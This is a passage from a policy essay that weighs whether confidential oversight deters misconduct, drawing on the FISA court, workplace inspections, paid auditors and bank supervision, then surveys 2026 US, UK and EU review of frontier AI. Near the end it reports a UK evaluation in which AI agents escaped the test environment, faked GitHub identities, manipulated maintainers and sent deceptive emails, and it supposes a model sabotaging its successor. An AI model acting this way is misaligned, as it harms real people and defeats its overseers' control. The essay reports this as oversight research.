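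Senior Justice Department lawyers missed this too, and Margulies points out that they had approved the first request. The inspector general called their approval a failure of both process and leadership. In Margulies's account, James Comey, then the FBI's director, and others at the bureau won the lawyers over partly by stressing its reputation for superior information, much as Hoover had done.

Horowitz could find what they had missed because his staff reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over a hundred people, whereas a FISC judge sees the application and whatever the government adds in reply to questions. He also had a reason to look. By the time he opened his review in March 2018, the surveillance had become a political fight, and the attorney general and members of Congress had asked for an inquiry.

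He then checked whether Page's case was unusual. His auditors picked 29 other applications and asked for the file of supporting documents that FBI rules require for each. The FBI could not find four of the files. The auditors found apparent errors or inadequately supported statements in all 25 of the other applications. The Justice Department and the FBI eventually told the FISC that the 29 applications contained 209 errors, but considered only four of them material.

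Four material errors in 29 applications is far fewer than the 17 significant ones in Page's four, but the comparison is only partly reassuring because the auditors were checking each statement against the file that was supposed to support it. This method catches a wrong date or an exaggerated claim, but not a fact that the FBI left out of both the file and the application, and omissions did much of the damage in Page's case. The audit therefore shows that the FBI was often careless with its paperwork, but it is weaker evidence that the FBI seldom misled the court as it did about Page.

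### Where the information came from

The table shows who raised each problem and how long that took. The last column gives the time between the main ruling or report and its publication.

| Problem | Who raised it | Time before it came to light | Wait until the public could read about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert list | The government, to the court | 2 years 8 months | 4½ years |
| Domestic messages in upstream data | The government, to the court | At least 2 years 8 months | 22 months |
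| Forbidden searches of upstream data | NSA's own reviewers, then the government | Up to 5 years | Weeks |
| FBI technique | The court, with an outside expert | Stopped before use | 6 months |
| Counternarcotics rules | The court | Stopped before use | 6 months |
| Legal basis of the phone-records program | Outside critics, after a leak | 7 years | None |
| Carter Page applications | An inspector general, after publicity | 3 years | None |

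The record only partly supports the view that secret review works for breaches of known rules but not for deciding whether a program should exist. The alert list and the phone-records program fit this view, since the same judge punished the breach and let the program continue. But in the Page case, the FBI was breaking its own accuracy rules, rules that everyone involved knew, and four judges in a row failed to notice. Bates and Collyer also went beyond enforcing rules. Bates held that part of a collection program was unlawful as it stood, and Collyer's resistance led the NSA to abandon one kind of collection.

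The source of the judges' information explains more of the cases. The court learned of problems with an agency's conduct only when someone inside the executive branch admitted them, and in Page's case nobody did so in time. The judges could see problems with a legal argument for themselves, as they did in 2025.

The judges could also have seen the weakness in the phone-records program in 2006. The government had never hidden that it wanted everyone's records, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they missed it. A more likely explanation is that nobody was there to argue against the government, and that other courts and scholars couldn't criticize a secret ruling. The court had outside advisers in its 2025 cases but not in 2006. Two refusals are too few to prove that the advisers made the difference, especially as ODNI's summaries don't include the advisers' arguments.

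### What each side takes from the record

Defenders of the court point first to its rulings from 2009 to 2011. Peter Swire, a privacy scholar who has advised two presidents, reviewed them order by order in expert testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird and considers the court's oversight effective. The judges cut off access to a major program for months, made the NSA count its mistakes and accepted new procedures only when the government had fixed the old ones. Critics object that the government reported most of these problems itself, but defenders have a good answer. The government reported them because it had to account regularly to the court for its conduct and needed the court's approval to continue.

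Critics reply that a court that relies on violators to report their own violations will learn of them late and only in part. *FISA Violations*, a paper that collects the court's complaints, states that the court cannot independently check compliance and that judges have repeatedly objected to delays. Critics also have the stronger argument about the phone records program, which secret review kept going for seven years before public challenge ended it in two.

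Both sides describe the same court accurately. The public would never have found the alert list or the bundled messages, so secret review was responsible for almost all the fixes for problems of that kind. In the earlier model's terms, s was above zero and c was close to zero. The phone-records program was the reverse, since the judges had approved it and outsiders needed only to know it existed to challenge it.

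If an AI model had more access to a company's code than its safety case describes, the problem would resemble the alert list. The decision to let a model train its successor at all is more like the decision to collect everyone's phone records, because outsiders could argue about it if they knew.

The NSA's excuse about the alert list was that no single person understood the whole system. The agency could therefore mislead the court without anyone deciding to lie, and AI developers could easily end up in the same position. The NSA had an inspector general, a large compliance staff and a duty to report its violations to a judge. A private company need not have any of these, so problems would be even less likely to reach its overseers.

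## Whether scrutiny deters when its findings stay private

The NSA reported its own violations because a judge could refuse its next request. A private developer would need a similar reason to behave properly before its reviewers arrived. Defenders of confidential oversight say that review provides one even if the public never learns the findings.

### What discovery has to cost

A firm tempted to break a rule can compare the gain with its expected loss, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss if discovered. Suppose a developer gains 10 by skipping a safeguard, perhaps because it can start using a new model some weeks sooner, and reviewers find out 30% of the time. If reviewers can only privately order it to add the safeguard, and complying means a loss of 5, the developer's expected loss is 1.5 and it skips the safeguard. If discovery means a loss of 40, the expected loss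 is 12 and the developer keeps the safeguard.

The table gives the expected loss for other values. The developer skips the safeguard whenever the figure is below 10.

| Cost of discovery | Reviewers find 10% | Reviewers find 30% | Reviewers find everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 40 | 4 | 12 | 40 |

Better detection can't make the private order an effective deterrent, because a developer will still accept a certain loss of 5 for a gain of 10. At a 30% discovery rate, the loss has to exceed about 33 to deter the developer.

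In the example, the developer keeps its gain after discovery, which is realistic if the gain is time. If the order also cancelled the gain, the developer would still come out 5.5 ahead on average, and it would keep skipping the safeguard unless reviewers caught it more than two-thirds of the time.

A weak private order still corrects three violations in ten, and those count towards s in the earlier model, but it does nothing to prevent the other seven.

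Reviewers could also impose a cost of 40 in private, by stopping a training run for two months, fining the company, or withdrawing permission to use the model. Confidentiality removes only the costs that other people impose, such as customers leaving, staff resigning or senators calling a hearing. Economists have tried to measure how much those costs matter in other industries.

### Inspections that seldom make the news

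From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms from the same industries and regions. The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

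The researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries because inspections often make firms keep better injury logs. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor records. An AI company's log of safety incidents would probably be misleading in the same way, because the company would record more incidents once reviewers started reading the log.

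A Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence as only moderate because the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its names and had to find a comparison group by matching. A larger study avoided this problem because the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had used a lottery to choose among hazardous workplaces, 13,251 of which entered the study. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3%, or 4% at the workplaces that inspectors reached. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

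The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), is more favorable, estimating that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the difference is probably due to method, because the lower estimate does not adjust for the 24% of workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later. Inspections likely have a real but modest benefit.

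These inspections were not secret, and employers must post citations where their workers can see them. But most inspections get little publicity, so the studies give a fair idea of what a visit achieves by itself. They are less informative about deterrence, because an employer that cleans up for fear of an inspection that never comes improves the comparison group and makes inspections look less useful. Levine acknowledged that the method doesn't measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces.

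The lesson for AI is therefore mostly about correction, since inspectors who can recognize hazards can get some of them fixed without a scandal. OSHA's inspectors had detailed standards and could spot a missing guardrail on sight, but reviewers of an internal AI model would have few settled standards to apply.

### One press release and 210 inspections

In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection passed an unannounced cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used these cutoffs as a natural experiment, since workplaces fined just above and just below them are much alike except for the local press coverage.

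After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the estimate depends a good deal on its assumptions, though both numbers are large.

The fines alone don't explain this. Workplaces improved only in areas where labor unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine. One food flavoring maker lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicized its violations.

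The calculation above, where publicity turned a small cost into a large one, is the best evidence that private findings deter less than public ones. A cleared body would give up that deterrence.

But the ratio of 210 to one should not carry over to AI. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the country's 8 million workplaces in 2016, so a lot of managers may hardly have known the regulator was active until they read about a fine at a nearby workplace. The few companies building frontier models would be well aware of a body that reviewed them several times a year.

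The result about unions is harder to apply to AI companies. AI researchers seldom belong to unions, but they are scarce and can easily find other jobs, which gives them the bargaining power that factory workers get from a union. If they could read the reviewers' findings, scrutiny might still have some deterrent effect even if the public never saw them. But under strict confidentiality, most staff wouldn't see the findings either.

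Fines, as well as publicity, can deter other firms. Johnson's draft cites research by Shimshack and Ward, which found that violations fell substantially across a whole state when Environmental Protection Agency inspections ended in a fine, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Other plants presumably had to hear about a fine to be deterred by it. A cleared body could tell the other developers about a fine in confidence, which is easier with five companies than with thousands.

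### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for inaccurate reports. But a plant could still buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

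Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
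- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The reform cut false passes by 80%. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at once reported more honestly under the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

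Average emissions from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which also faced the harshest penalties. The auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, so this is evidence that findings can change behavior without reaching the press. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, so being caught had serious consequences once the reports were believable.

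Increasing the number of inspections had a much smaller effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate experiment that doubled the rate at which the same kind of regulator inspected plants and required it to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspect poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. When it could choose, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and the suspected worst polluters up to ten times. The researchers estimate that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one, even though it had poor information about which plants were dirty.

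The calculation explains both results. An extra inspection raises the chance of discovery, but that hardly matters to a plant whose violation is too small for the regulator to punish. Honest auditors raised the chance of discovery at the plants that had the most to fear from it.

The experiment is a warning to AI developers that have pledged to hire their own auditors, because professional standards and the threat of losing a license did not keep auditors honest while the client could replace them. The researchers introduced the four reforms together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Copying only the central fund might therefore achieve little.

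Parts of the reform would be hard to copy. With only a few qualified testing groups and developers, random assignment would offer little variety, and a group that annoyed one client could lose a large part of its future income. Repeating the readings is also harder, because two teams testing a model for sabotage might design quite different tests and disagree in good faith, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers.

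### Bank examiners and their private warnings

Bank supervision is the closest parallel to a cleared AI oversight body. American examiners can see a bank's internal records, talk to its managers and write findings that the bank must keep confidential. A typical finding is a "matter requiring attention", a warning that the bank has to fix something. Examiners also rate each bank from 1 (the best) to 5, and these ratings are secret too.

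Supervisory attention seems to make banks safer. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra scrutiny, even when a bank of the same size in another district does not. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that a district's top five get 15 to 50% more supervisory hours than similar-sized banks elsewhere. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that the closely watched banks held safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

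Examiners also know a lot about which banks are in trouble. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of every American commercial bank examination from 2000 to 2023 and found that the secret ratings strongly predicted which banks would fail within a year. Troubled banks often corrected their published accounts just after an examination, and these corrections explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years.

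State and federal examiners take turns at some banks, and the federal ones are tougher. Correia and colleagues used this rotation to test whether stricter examiners make a difference. Banks that happened to get the federal team as the 2008 crisis began admitted more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, against an average failure rate of 3.4%, because regulators shut down weak banks that softer examiners would have left open. The downside was less lending during a recession.

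This record shows that confidential findings can have real effects, but it does not show that confidentiality is harmless, because regulators can follow private warnings with public action. More than 80% of the banks that failed in those years had first received a public enforcement order, compared with 35% of the others. Regulators can also close a bank outright, so a banker who reads a private warning knows that a public order or closure may follow.

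### Silicon Valley Bank

Private warnings did not prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies. When it failed on March 10, 2023, it still had 31 open supervisory findings, about triple the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its own conduct, published that year.

The examiners had noticed much of what was wrong. They criticized the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but only in written advice or conversation, and made no formal finding on it until November 2022. In November 2021 they issued six findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. Because they had rated the bank satisfactory only that July, some asked whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal order to fix the bank's management, and the bank failed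 before they delivered it.

The findings had few consequences for the bank. The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank's directors often treated them as a compliance exercise. Managers whose pay depended on short-term profit had no financial reason to take them more seriously. When the bank broke its own limit on interest-rate risk in April 2022, managers changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

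In September 2026, Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first results of an independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. She said supervisors had known of the bank's main weaknesses at least nine months before it failed (EconoTimes, 2026). The first installment mostly reassesses three earlier government reports, as Campbell (2026) points out in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, so it adds little independent confirmation. But those reports' findings already support her point.

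Here the deterrence calculation must also include the chance that reviewers act on what they find. In the example with a 30% chance of discovery and a cost of 40, the developer keeps the safeguard only if reviewers act more than five times in six. If they act half the time, the expected cost falls to 6 and the developer drops the safeguard. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors were likely to find problems but unlikely to act on them promptly.

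Much of what went wrong in the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank could happen with an AI developer. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and its good ratings as a smaller bank made examiners slow to find fault with it. Reviewers who had approved a developer's last model might be equally slow to find fault with the next one. The Federal Reserve also blamed a consensus-driven culture in which staff kept collecting evidence instead of acting. AI reviewers would have even more reason to wait, since their evidence would be less familiar and the company would probably warn them that a delay would help China.

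One difference is that depositors eventually forced action by withdrawing over $40 billion in a day once they lost confidence. Nobody outside an AI developer can force action in this way over a model that only its staff can use.

Private findings are also easy to withdraw quietly. In February 2026, the head of the agency that supervises national banks told their chief executives that he was reviewing its outstanding private warnings to see whether they fitted a new focus on "material financial risks", Bloomberg Law (2026) reported. The Fed began a similar review and, according to PYMNTS, expected to settle the clear-cut cases by the end of March. The change may be sensible, and the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, argues that examiners had drifted towards trivial matters. But the institute concedes in its own letter that the public can't see the specifics of any examination,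 so outsiders can't tell whether regulators are dropping trivial warnings or important ones.

### What happened when bank orders became public

Until 1989, regulators' formal orders against banks were also secret. Congress then required regulators to publish them, and Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) studied the effect in *Observing Enforcement*. They identified many of the earlier secret orders from public notices that regulators issued when the orders ended.

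Regulators issued more orders after the change and issued them sooner. In counties with many newspapers, they became 40% more likely to act and did so 31% faster, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. Kleymenova and Tomy attribute this to the regulators' concern for their own reputations. If they are right, secrecy weakens the reviewers' incentives as well as the firm's, since a reviewer who fails to act on a finding for nine months risks no public embarrassment.

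Publication had drawbacks too. Uninsured depositors withdrew their money from banks that received orders, and those banks failed nearly nine months sooner than banks that got orders under the old rules, even though their capital and loans had improved. The orders also became 46% longer and contained more boilerplate.

The timing makes these findings less certain, because the law passed during a wave of savings and loan failures, when regulators had many other reasons to get tougher. Kleymenova and Tomy tested for that, and their results held up. The contrast between counties is also some evidence against that explanation, because the crisis alone would not obviously make regulators act faster where people read more newspapers.

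The strongest reason for secrecy in banking mostly doesn't apply to AI developers, because they have no depositors who could quickly ruin them by withdrawing their money. Developers have a different reason for secrecy, since a detailed finding might teach someone how to steal or misuse a model. That reason justifies withholding the technical details, but a regulator could still disclose that a company ignored an order.

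### Whether confidentiality makes firms more candid

Supporters of confidential review reply that firms will tell reviewers more if what they say stays private. Bankers made this kind of argument in 1985, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed publishing its orders. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the proposal, according to *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), and banks warned that it could cause runs. Economists have since argued that a bank that fears exposure will cooperate less with its examiners.

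The same arithmetic shows when confidentiality should lead to more disclosure. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw in its own model. It loses 5 if it confesses to reviewers in private and 20 if it confesses in public. If it hides the flaw, there is a 30% chance that reviewers find out, and the penalty for concealment is 40, so it loses 12 on average. The developer will therefore confess in private, though it would have hidden the flaw if it could only confess in public.

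If the penalty for concealment is only 5, hiding carries an expected penalty of 1.5, and the developer keeps quiet even in private. Candor, like deterrence, therefore depends on discovery being worse for the developer than confession. Developers would probably disclose very little to a body that promised secrecy and punished nobody.

Direct evidence is scarce, because nobody has a good measure of what firms would have said under other rules. After 1989, bank regulators relied more on signals the public could also see, such as bad loans and low capital. Perhaps banks had stopped confiding in them, or perhaps regulators preferred grounds they could defend publicly. Kleymenova and Tomy's data can't show which explanation is right.

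Other evidence shows that secrecy alone does not produce honesty. Gujarat's auditors filed false readings in reports that went only to the plant and the regulator, and the NSA misdescribed its alert list to a secret court for more than two years. Failing banks corrected their accounts only after an examiner visited. The bank example partly supports the opposite view, because the accounts were public and the truth came out in a confidential examination. But the examiners were on site and had the right to see the books, so the banks may have had little choice.

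Silicon Valley Bank was at times candid with its supervisors. In 2022, one of its directors told them that controls always lag growth. That October, managers told them that interest income would fall, not rise as they had expected. The supervisors issued a finding in November and planned to lower a rating, but the bank failed before they did so.

Candor probably matters more in overseeing AI than in overseeing banks. A bank examiner can check a loan against the borrower's payments, but an engineer inside the company is usually the first to see a model behave strangely, and an outsider might need months to reproduce what happened. Reviewers would depend heavily on such people volunteering what they know. A promise of confidentiality protects the engineer less than it protects the employer, because managers would still learn who had talked unless the reviewers kept that from them too.

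## Confidential review of frontier AI since 2025

Since June 2026 the United States has run a form of confidential review for frontier AI. It falls well short of the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, because the reviewers are officials who answer to the President and developers can decline to take part. But it lets outsiders test a company's unreleased model under a promise of secrecy, so its first six months are more direct evidence than any comparison with wiretaps or banks.

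### The executive order and its first interventions

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", the outside organizations that get it ahead of everyone else. The government helps choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorize the government to require a license.

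It does not mention internal use. Because the 30 days count back from a planned release, a company never has to offer a model it intends to keep in-house. A developer may ask whether a model still under development is covered, which could alert the NSA to an internal system, but nothing requires the developer to ask. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that secretly sabotaged its own successor could go through the whole process without anyone checking for sabotage.

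The government soon showed that it could compel companies as well as ask them. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and the company suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief from a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, the bureau had never before used this power to control access to a model. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30.

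Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The company complied, although Sam Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests that developers probably expected resisting to be worse for them than cooperating.

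These interventions count against the prediction that secret reviewers approve nearly everything. But in both cases the government controlled who outside the company could use a model. As far as outsiders know, holding GPT-5.6 back for two weeks did not limit what OpenAI's own staff did with it. The delay also prolonged the period when only insiders and selected partners could study the model.

### The unpublished framework

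The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 White House staff went through the final version with invited companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Uninvited companies learned nothing, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating firms would get the details.

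Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended these meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, based on their accounts, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review. The model stays in a high-security environment for 30 days, where employees have limited access and detailed logs record who uses it.

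Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, read this last provision as a sign that a company's own staff would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while officials tested it. If she is right, the provision is a rare case of a government arrangement that directly limits internal use.

Several things make the limit less impressive. The account is brief and second-hand, and the limit may apply only to the copy that reviewers are testing. It is more likely meant to prevent theft than to keep a model from doing harm inside the company. Officials also reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible. If employees had already used a model for six months, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4, a 30-day limit would cover only the last sixth of that time, by which point the model had probably done most of its internal work.

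### The reasons for secrecy

The order classified the benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Asked why the administration would not publish the framework, the official told Axios that having unclassified material "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported two other defenses: national security, and that the document was still evolving.

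Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an adversary could learn from the benchmark what the NSA can measure, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Other critics also objected to the secrecy, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared too much regulation and described the framework as a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, worried that there would not be enough. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued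 that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to put the work under civilian control. Without the text, outsiders could not judge whether Thierer or the nonprofit had the better case.

### What a lawsuit obtained

Protect Democracy filed freedom-of-information requests with four federal offices on August 7 and sued them on September 1, as it recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It requested the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It also requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies look for software flaws.

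The brief asked the court to hurry because other people had decisions to make. California's legislators, for example, were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. If that is right, the secrecy was already making public oversight harder by keeping information from legislators, although the review had reassured nobody.

In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month.

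On October 30 the government announced that it was withholding all 30 of the records it had found, 60 pages in total. It supplied only an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
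- 28 messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model

The messages on this list begin on June 25, five weeks before officials finished the framework, so the government was clearing partners before it had settled the rules for choosing them. The government also named no separate legal opinion as the basis for the program, only a draft of the order.

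The government first cited national security to withhold the framework and the messages, but that exemption protects only classified information. This is hard to reconcile with an official's remark in August that seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been imprecise. The government also cited commercial confidentiality, because the labs had supplied the partners' names from their customer lists. The executive branch used to hide surveillance to protect its own secrets, and here it also cites the companies' secrets as a reason to hide a government decision about who gets a powerful model first.

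By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the basic facts that outsiders lacked, including which models the framework covered.

### The testing center that stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, already tested frontier models and published some of its results. Its parent agency, NIST (2025), reported that CAISI had worked with its British counterpart to identify security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Both companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made.

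The case is good evidence that reviewers with confidential access can find problems in frontier AI and get them fixed. The agency was praising its own unit, but the companies had little reason to invent flaws in their own products. The case is much weaker evidence about internal deployment, because the reviewers were looking for security weaknesses and did not examine what the companies let the systems do in-house.

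About a week after the June order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the time, officials were growing more worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

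Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sent the White House a letter asking it to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and praised CAISI's earlier report on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The pause was selective. In late November, NIST's list of CAISI's work included three assessments of Chinese models that came out after the order. Two were of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The third, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Moonshot AI's model trailed leading American models. The list had no new assessment of an American model.

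Secrecy would have protected little in these cases, because the Chinese companies were releasing their models' weights and anyone could test them. Even so, Americans can now read their government's findings about Chinese models but not about the models most of them use. Readers who see published warnings only about foreign models could easily conclude that the government has no worries about domestic ones.

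### What Britain publishes

The UK AI Security Institute tests American models too, with the developers' cooperation, and publishes much of what it learns. On December 1, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was well protected and had no planted weaknesses. A typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the family whose release the White House had slowed in June, never succeeded.

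The institute also said the task was easier because it had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to give both models a "Critical" cyber rating.

The American benchmark covers the same kind of ability in the same kind of model as the British report, but its results are secret. The British report gives the outcome, the cost and the caveats without a usable method of attack, which weakens the claim that an overseer cannot safely publish a verdict on a dangerous capability. The report doesn't show that the American government should publish the benchmark itself, since developers could train their models on the test questions.

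The institute has also disclosed its own mistakes. In a cyber evaluation in July, AI agents took what UK AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Nolan reports 19 unauthorized actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities on GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software projects, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safety filters. Its researchers still did not fully understand why the agents had left the test environment and pursued real targets.

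These conditions are closer to internal use, where staff often work with helpful-only models, than to customer use, so the incident is a useful warning about internal deployment. But the institute tests what models can do and does not review what a particular company lets them do at work. An agency that copied its openness could still know little about internal deployment.

### Laws that ask about internal use

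California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. It requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own frontier models. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to very large harms, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report certain incidents within 15 days, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

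The summaries are confidential, but the law also requires some public disclosure. Each developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The law forbids materially false statements about the framework. Starting in 2027, the state must also publish anonymized information about incidents each year. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, requires similar summaries and takes effect in January 2027.

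Kwon and Casper found that neither law provides an independent way to check these summaries, and a company that never looked for a problem would have nothing to report. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of the cost of training a frontier model, so it gives developers little reason to disclose a problem that would be expensive to admit. The ban on false statements may be a stronger deterrent, because a developer caught misleading the state could also face lawsuits and bad publicity.

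Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report should describe how the company has used the model so far, including any use in developing or testing other models. This is close to what Stix and colleagues would want to know, but the report is due only when the company puts the model on the European market.

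European law is unclear on whether it covers a model that a company never sells. The preamble to the AI Act exempts models that serve purely internal processes, but also says that models with systemic risk should always have to follow the rules.

### The White House accord

The newest arrangement relies on private auditors. On September 29, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On December 3, the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

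Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has set the standards, and an auditor who starts work in early January can only check a company against its own rules. Companies that hire their own auditors can also replace them, which was the weakness in Gujarat's system.

The accord could still apply to more internal use than the executive order does, depending on what the standards cover. A company's controls on who may use a model, and for what, apply whether or not it sells the model.

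The table compares the arrangements on the two points that matter most here.

| Arrangement | Does it reach a model that the company never releases? | What can the public read? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Only if the company asks | The order, but not the framework or any result |
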